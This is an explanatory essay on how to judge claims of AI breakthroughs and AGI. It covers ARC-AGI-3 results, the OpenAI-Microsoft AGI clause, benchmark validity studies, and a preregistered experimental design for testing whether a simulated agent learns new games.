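An outside test can confirm a system's score without explaining it. To explain the score, other researchers need to rebuild the system, preferably from its code. Researchers rebuilt DeepMind's Atari player, and simpler programs by Liang and colleagues suggested that part of its success came from assumptions built into its network. Researchers could remove components from Frieder's entry one at a time and see how far its score falls. They can't do this with GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI sells access to the model without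 releasing its weights.

ARC Prize requires replication for a result to be official. Teams must publish their code before they receive their private scores, so they can't see their score and then keep the method secret.

Rival groups also show what they think of an idea by using it. *ARC-AGI-3* traces chain-of-thought from research software wrapped around GPT-3, through internal OpenAI projects called Q* and Strawberry, to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. Test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights while the network works on the test puzzles, stood out in the 2024 competition, and the NVIDIA team that won in 2025 used it. Adoption by competitors is good evidence that an idea is useful, since they have little reason to spend money on one that doesn't work, but it is weaker evidence that the problem matters. By the end of 2024, at least seven well-funded startups had shifted their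 priorities towards ARC-AGI, and they may have been following the publicity as much as the science.

Researchers can sometimes recognize a breakthrough only in hindsight. Constantin first dated backpropagation to 1986, then added that it went back to Paul Werbos's doctoral thesis of 1974. A major advance on her scale had attracted little notice for twelve years. Recent work can also look more important than it turns out to be. Neural Turing machines, the newest item on her list, haven't become a standard part of leading language models, while the transformer has.

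ARC Prize's verdict on o3 has held up so far. Reasoning models became the basis of coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and in 2026 ARC Prize still called test-time reasoning the key innovation. GPT-6 Astra is only three months old, so it is too early to know whether researchers will see its game scores as a breakthrough or as part of a continuing improvement.

### When a contract depended on AGI

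For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if someone decided that AGI had arrived (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is vague for a contract. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement replaced that definition with a financial one, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

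That threshold is precise, but it doesn't measure whether AI can learn to solve problems in new domains on its own. A popular chatbot could meet it without ever learning anything new, and a program that learned every game children taught it might miss it because it earned no money.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 regardless.

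A panel made sense because, as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains, OpenAI had an incentive to declare AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. But the announcement named neither the experts nor the criteria they would use. Two experts could agree on every fact about GPT-6 Astra and still vote differently if one applied OpenAI's charter and the other applied ARC Prize's definition, which requires learning as efficient as a person's.

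A survey finding that 30% of researchers believe AGI has arrived would mean little if each had a different definition in mind. Even with a shared definition, the survey would measure only their beliefs, and many of them would be relying on the same few published scores. A survey would be more informative if it asked the same researchers every year whether a particular result had changed how they work. Their answers would record their hindsight in a form that others could check.

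The companies removed the reason for the panel after six months. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* announced that revenue-share payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead. By September, when Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right. The change removed one motive for claiming AGI, but it also removed the only occasion on which OpenAI would have had to convince an independent panel that the claim was true.

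### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Panels, prize organizers and outside testers all need tests that measure what they are meant to measure, a property psychologists call *construct validity*. A puzzle test has construct validity as a measure of learning if the people or machines that score higher on it are better learners.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 tests of language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Some of the findings were:

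| Finding | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Contested definitions made up 47.8% of the total. The percentages are approximate because the experts didn't always agree. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

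The 16.0% figure matters most for claims of a breakthrough. Suppose two equally good models each have a 72% chance of answering any question correctly. On separate sets of 100 questions, their scores would often differ by 6 points or more by chance, and a company could announce the higher score as a record.

The choice of questions can mislead too. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

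*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes from this review that the lack of evidence makes many tests "largely useless, misleading". This goes too far, because Bean and colleagues counted only what papers reported, and a test can be valid even if its makers never published evidence that it is. But a company that announces a breakthrough on such a test should have to supply the missing evidence.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for evidence in the scores themselves. They ran 53 models on 56 tests, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 of safety. If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank the models similarly, and tests of different things should agree less. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation:

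ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n* × (*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, then Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The value of ρ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Tests of one capability often agreed as closely with tests of another as with each other. Safety tests meant to measure the same thing often agreed only weakly. In some cases, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, affected agreement more than sharing a subject. BBQ-accuracy, a widely reported measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did.

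A record score on a reasoning test may therefore show only that a model has improved overall. The test still has some value, because several abilities may really improve together as models get larger and train on better data. But it is risky to announce progress in one particular ability based on a single test.

Desai and colleagues left out tests that take more than one exchange with the model, so their results don't cover games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Those games seem to measure something that the older puzzles don't, since some models that do well on the puzzles, such as Inkling 2 Small, fail almost completely at the games. To show that this is the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, researchers would need other tests of learning that rank the models in a similar order. GPT-6.2 Astra came first both in the games and with the simulated humanoid, but a model that was better at everything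 would also have done that.

### Retreating standards and honest corrections

Defenders of AI often complain that whenever a machine meets a standard, sceptics replace it with a harder one. Chollet's statements about ARC give this complaint some support. In 2019 he wrote that ARC could measure a human-like form of general fluid intelligence. In January 2025, a few weeks after o3's high score, he called it the simplest possible assessment of fluid intelligence and said that passing it showed only that a system had more than zero. His original paper had many caveats, but his emphasis had clearly changed.

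Changing one's mind about a test isn't always evasion. A rule for weighing evidence helps to show the difference:

odds after a pass = odds before × Pr(pass, with the ability) / Pr(pass, without it)

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a system can learn unfamiliar tasks, which is odds of 0.25. She expects a system that can learn them to pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one that can't to pass 5% of the time. If the system passes, her odds rise to 0.25 × 0.90/0.05 = 4.5, a probability of about 82%, and she should largely concede that it can learn unfamiliar tasks.

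Now suppose she learns that the system had practised on a million similar puzzles, and she decides that even a system without the ability would pass 60% of the time. The odds become 0.25 × 0.90/0.60 = 0.375, a probability of about 27%. Raising the estimate from 5% to 60% is an honest correction if she has evidence of the practice, such as the ARC colour code that appeared in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, but not if her only reason is that the machine passed.

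A critic who asks for a new test after a machine passes the old one should therefore be able to give a reason that doesn't depend on the machine's success, and ideally show that she gave it beforehand. She should also accept what the old test was supposed to show, unless she has found a fault in it. And she should say what result would change her mind next time, before anyone gets that result.

ARC Prize does fairly well by these standards. In September 2026 it wrote that it had made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Neither the launch announcement nor the technical paper includes that warning, but the foundation clearly held the view before Astra played. The technical paper calls the gap between AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target" that will need new versions of the test. *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025),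 a summary of a talk, states that high scores on these tests don't show that a system is AGI.

ARC Prize also called the results "a major milestone worth celebrating" and accepted that Astra had done what the games required, which was to work out how an unfamiliar world behaves and reach goals without specific instructions. It admitted that its own forecast about action efficiency had been wrong. If it had been trying to play down the results, it would more likely have attributed them to the harness.

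ARC Prize's reasons for wanting a new test also don't depend on the scores. The games had fixed rules and definite endings before any model played them. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to address a different weakness, in creating new ideas, which the foundation calls the "invention gap". The new test will be an honest next step if ARC Prize states, before the first scores arrive, what a pass would show.

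The foundation's broader claims are weaker. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI as "the only AI benchmark that measures our progress towards general intelligence". It is awkward to say this while systems are failing the test and then stress its narrow scope once they pass. The test's design principle is "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so the designers look for tasks that AI does badly on, and each new version starts with low AI scores. A low first score on ARC-AGI-4 would show that they had found such tasks, but not how many others remain.

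### What the judges have at stake

AI companies have the most obvious interest in declaring breakthroughs. ARC Prize notes that organisations have used ARC scores to promote product launches and raise money. OpenAI examined the official harness after its model scored badly on it, and a company with a high score would have had less reason to look. Despite its interest in a better score, OpenAI was right that the settings mattered a great deal.

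Test makers need people to care about their tests, and a new gap between human and machine performance attracts attention. ARC Prize's 2026 competitions drew 8,466 teams, compared with 1,430 in 2024. ARC Prize also takes money from the industry it judges. In November 2025 it announced donations from five AI labs, said that these would not affect its scoring, and appointed academics to audit its methods. One of them was Melanie Mitchell, whose research questions how well ARC scores measure a model's grasp of concepts. Academic auditors are a better safeguard than a promise, though they can check only what the foundation lets them see.

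Critics have interests as well. Someone who has argued for years that AI can't do something may be reluctant to admit that it now can. The Decoder, which sells subscriptions by promising "hype-free coverage", wrote in November 2025 that ARC-AGI was becoming a metric for marketing departments. The same article argued that the test had succeeded in pushing research towards reasoning and adaptation, a more generous judgement than its headline about "relentless AI optimization" suggests.

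Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome, so statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Poetiq, for example, reported that many models did worse on the semi-private puzzles and said it expected its own ARC-AGI-1 scores to fall there too. It had nothing obvious to gain by saying so while promoting a record.

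## What a convincing demonstration would look like

Companies, test makers and critics could avoid many disputes by agreeing on a test before anyone runs it. Suppose a company has trained a simulated dog to fetch and says the dog can now learn other games by itself. The dog's program could be a small network or a large language model with a harness. A simulation is enough to test this claim, because the company doesn't claim that a physical robot could play too.

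### Choosing the claim

"It learns new games by itself" could mean three different things, so the company should write down which one it is claiming. Each claim includes the one before it:

- *Solving a new task.* In a game nobody prepared it for, the dog reaches a standard that the organisers set in advance, within a limited number of attempts and without human help. It may succeed at once, so it needn't learn anything.
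- *Learning at a newcomer's pace.* The dog gets better at the game with practice, and needs no more practice than a typical person who is new to it.
- *Learning a series.* The dog learns several games at that pace, learns each one faster than a twin that skipped the earlier games, and can still play the earlier ones at the end.

Psychologists make this commitment through *preregistration*, which means publishing the hypothesis, method and planned analysis before collecting any data. It became common after many published findings could not be reproduced. In one large project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI need it even more, because researchers can try another version for a few cents.

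Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on *anchoring*, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. The versions differed in such things as the model, the prompt and how extreme answers were handled. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that language models show strong anchoring, no anchoring or the opposite effect. A company could similarly test its dog under hundreds of settings and publish only the best result.

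The plan should therefore give the exact version of the program, every prompt word for word, the limits on computing and retries, the main measure of success, the rule for deciding whether the dog passed, and the reasons for which organisers may discard a run. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their trial runs. Somebody who tried fifteen prompts may, without doing anything wrong, have chosen the one that gave the expected answer. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, and AI conferences and journals did not require it.

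The plan should also set the human baseline in advance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation moved its baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player, and raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. The foundation had sensible reasons, including that one lucky run could set the old baseline, and scores rose by only about half a percentage point. But few people would trust a company's result if it changed the pass mark for its own AI system after seeing the scores.

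### Freezing the dog and inventing the game

The company next gives the organisers a complete copy of the AI system, including its weights, harness and stored notes. The organisers record a *hash* of the files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. If the company won't hand over the system, the organisers can only record its version and the date, which is weaker evidence because a company can change a model without changing its name. From then on, the developers can't change the system, but it can still write notes or adjust its own weights using whatever learning procedure it had at the start.

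Outsiders then invent the second game. They might choose one in which one player hides a hat and the other searches for it, moving only while the hider's back is turned. A searcher who moves at the wrong time goes back to the door. Finding the hat ends the round, and the players swap roles. Hide-and-seek would be a poor choice because it is the obvious game to prepare for and appears in a language model's training text. The outsiders should compare the new game with the dog's earlier training to judge which grade of novelty it reaches. They should also test whether a program can win by playing at random, because ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that players could beat some early games by brute force.

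The dog must also be physically able to play. *The Animal-AI Environment* warns that researchers can't assume an artificial system can push objects or get around obstacles, so the organisers should check beforehand that the dog can cross a room and pick up a hat.

Early studies of real dogs lacked such checks and concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes experiments in which a person carried a reward in a container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container. The dogs did badly at finding the reward. Later research found that the container had distracted them, and other tests suggest that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

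### What a newcomer would know

The organisers also need human newcomers, who should control the same simulated dog. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI the same instructions, response format and tools, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. ARC Prize gave its testers and the models the same short prompt and told both which actions were available, but didn't tell either that this was an ARC test. For the hat game, the instructions could be "You are playing a game with another player. Try to win," with a list of the keys. The organisers shouldn't mention the hat or turned backs.

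A comparison between people and AI can be unfair even when both get the same instructions. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of grids. People had needed fewer steps than AI in the original games, but the researchers didn't find this advantage in the text versions. The text versions match the originals only roughly, since some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, but the result suggests that the form of a game can affect who seems to learn it faster. Organisers might reasonably give the dog's program a list of visible objects instead of a picture, as long as the list leaves out hidden objects, such as a hat behind the sofa.

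*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan and Togelius, 2019) concludes that there is no completely fair way to compare people and AI on a game. This is a serious problem for claims about a newcomer's pace. In the plan, the organisers can at best list the known differences between people and AI. The problem matters much less when they compare the dog with its twin, because both have the same senses and controls.

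### Limiting attempts and recording help

The program gets one run at each game, with a limit of, say, 40 rounds. Without a limit, it could succeed by trying almost everything. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 preview competition took 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. ARC Prize also refused to use its online players' results as a baseline, because some might have practised without logging in.

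Organisers should record everything people do during the run, including restarts. Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, in *Raising AI*, list nine kinds of tutoring that would make a good checklist:

- giving extra rewards for promising moves
- splitting the task into parts
- starting with an easier version
- choosing which situations the learner practises
- moving the learner's body for it
- demonstrating the task
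- telling the learner what to do at each moment
- explaining the task beforehand
- doing the task together

Some of this help is easy to overlook. Bieger and colleagues found that stopping an attempt that was making no progress and starting another could help their simple learning program. An engineer who restarts the simulation whenever the dog gets stuck in a corner may therefore be teaching it. Children get all nine kinds of help, so help doesn't make the dog's learning worthless, but the company can't then say that the dog learned alone. A fair comparison would give the human newcomers the same help.

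### Ruling out other explanations

Even a dog that passes may not have done so for the reason its makers give. Each control below would produce a different result if the rival explanation were right:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The company had prepared the dog for this game | Outsiders invent the game after the freeze | The dog does much worse than on games the company chose |
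| Fetch made no difference | A twin that never learned fetch | The twin learns just as fast |
| Any earlier lessons would have helped as much | A twin that learned something unrelated, such as ringing a bell | This twin also learns just as fast |
| The other player gives the dog hints, as Clever Hans's questioners did | A player who doesn't know the hypothesis or which dog is which | The dog's lead disappears |
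| The dog learned a routine for one role | Swapped roles | It finds hats but can't hide them |
| The dog memorised places | Changed hiding places | It goes back to the old places |
| The improvement was temporary | A retest after a delay, with no practice in between | It plays like a beginner again |

Comparing the dog with each twin tests something different. If the dog beats only the twin that had no lessons, it may have learned something as general as "do what gets praise". That would still be useful transfer, but it wouldn't come from learning fetch in particular.

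A program that nobody runs for a month can't forget anything, so the dog should do other tasks during the delay. The organisers should then start a new session, keeping only what the system normally stores, and test the dog on both the hat game and fetch.

### How many games and how many dogs?

The series claim needs the most data because it depends on a difference between groups. The following design, with invented numbers, tests its first step, from fetch to one new game. Three groups of five dogs play each new game: one group learned fetch, one learned to ring a bell, and one had no lessons. The company trains every dog separately, since five copies of one dog would tend to make the same mistakes. Each dog plays 40 rounds, and its score is the percentage it wins, so a dog that learns sooner scores higher.

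The organisers decide that a lead of 10 percentage points would matter, which is four extra wins in 40 rounds. Two kinds of variation could hide or imitate such a lead. Fetch may help more in some games than in others, and the plan assumes that the true lead varies between games with a standard deviation of 15 points. Dogs with the same training also differ, here with a standard deviation of 20 points on any one game. With *k* dogs in each group, the variance of the lead measured in one game is

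variance = 15² + 2 × 20²/*k*

For five dogs this is 225 + 160 = 385. The number of games needed is then about

games = (1.96 + 1.28)² × variance / 10² + 2

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 points. The final 2 is a small correction for estimating the variance from the results. The answer is 42.4, so the organisers need 43 games.

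| Dogs per group in each game | Games needed | Dogs needed in all three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 330 |
| 5 | 43 | 645 |
| 20 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Unlimited | 26 | Unlimited |

Even with an unlimited number of dogs, the organisers would need 26 games, because a small set of games might happen to suit a dog that knows fetch. Simulated dogs are fairly easy to produce, but people have to invent and check every game, so five dogs per group is a reasonable compromise.

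With 43 games, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a measured lead of 4 could easily be chance. A lead of 8, with a plausible range of 2 to 14, would be good evidence that fetch helped. The dogs have to beat both sets of twins, and a 90% chance of detecting each lead gives at least an 80% chance of detecting both. The organisers should first estimate the two kinds of variation in a small trial, using games that they then discard.

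This experiment covers only one step of a series. To test the whole claim, the organisers would teach each dog a third and fourth game in random order, and compare it each time with dogs that had skipped the earlier games. They would measure savings (the share of practice that earlier games made unnecessary) and retest the dogs on the old games at the end.

Nobody could train a leading language model five times for each game, so organisers would have to use separate sessions of one model, some with its notes from fetch and some without. This would test that model fairly, but the result might not apply to the next model.

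A single video is much weaker evidence. Suppose a dog that has learned nothing does something that looks brilliant in one round out of 50. If the company films 200 rounds, the chance of catching at least one such moment is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A striking video is therefore likely whether or not the dog can learn. An uncut video of every round would be better, but it would still show one dog in one game, with no twin.

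### What existing results show

None of the main results came from a test quite like this, but they can be compared with the three claims:

| Result | Solves a new task | Learns at a newcomer's pace | Learns a series |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agent (2021) | Yes, within one family of games | No | No |
| AdA in XLand (2023) | Yes, within one family of games | Partly | No |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 (September 2026) | Yes | Yes, counted in actions | Not tested |
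| GPT-6.2 Astra with a simulated humanoid (November 2026) | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Apollo 2 robot at Mercedes-Benz (November 2026) | No, trained for the job | Not tested | Not tested |

The XLand agent's experience with earlier games gave it a clear head start when it trained on hand-written tasks. But its developers arranged that training, and the agent needed far more practice than a person would. AdA improved about as fast as people, but only in the kind of world it had trained on, and it lost its memory between tasks.

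Astra has the strongest result. ARC Prize found that, with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level. It is less certain that Astra solved a new task, since OpenAI may have trained it on similar games.

ARC Prize didn't measure whether playing one game helped Astra with another. The files that Frieder's agent keeps could in principle help with later games. Researchers could test this by comparing the agent with a copy whose files they erase before each new game.

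The simulated humanoid is rated only "partly" because the testers told the models what to do and some tasks were familiar chores, like watering plants. The best evidence for the series claim comes from experiments by Qin and colleagues, which are not in the table. In those experiments, experience gave agents a faster start on closely related machine-learning problems.

### Can a finite test show generality?

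A critic could say that 43 games prove nothing about the next one, let alone every possible game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that neither passing nor failing one test proves whether a system has a capacity. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the subject but fails because of nerves.

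The critic is right about the claim that a system can learn anything, since no test could establish it and it isn't true of any person. But the company can make a narrower claim about a fixed pool of games. Suppose outsiders write 500 games and draw 43 at random, and the dog reaches the standard in all 43. If it would fail in 7% of the pool, it would pass all 43 less than 5% of the time. We could therefore be fairly confident that it would reach the standard in at least 93% of the pool.

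This gives no such guarantee for games outside the pool. Games from one studio may share patterns that the designers haven't noticed, so several groups should write them independently. If the dog does equally well on every group's games, it will probably do well on games from another group too.

### Would people pass?

Many people would fail a strict version of this test. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the plays succeeded, and the secret games are harder.

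It would be unreasonable to conclude that an AI system can't learn because it failed a game that most people also fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions *anthropodenial*, the primatologist Frans de Waal's word for a similar mistake about animals, and applies the idea to critics who hold models to standards people wouldn't meet. The organisers of a test should therefore set the standard from the results of everyone who tried the game for the first time, including those who failed. If only four people in ten finish a game, a system that doesn't finish it has done no worse than the typical person.

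ARC Prize's baseline leaves them out, so Astra's lead over a typical newcomer is probably larger than its published figures show. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a claim of "human-level" performance also depends on the test and on which people are sampled. Educated adults would be a strange standard for a game that six-year-olds play, and a company should test children of that age if it claims only to match them.

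The series claim is the most likely to set too high a standard, since people may not learn a fourth unfamiliar game any faster than the first. The organisers can test this by giving people the same series and comparing them with newcomers who start at the fourth game. If the earlier games don't help people either, the dog probably failed to speed up because of how the organisers chose the games.
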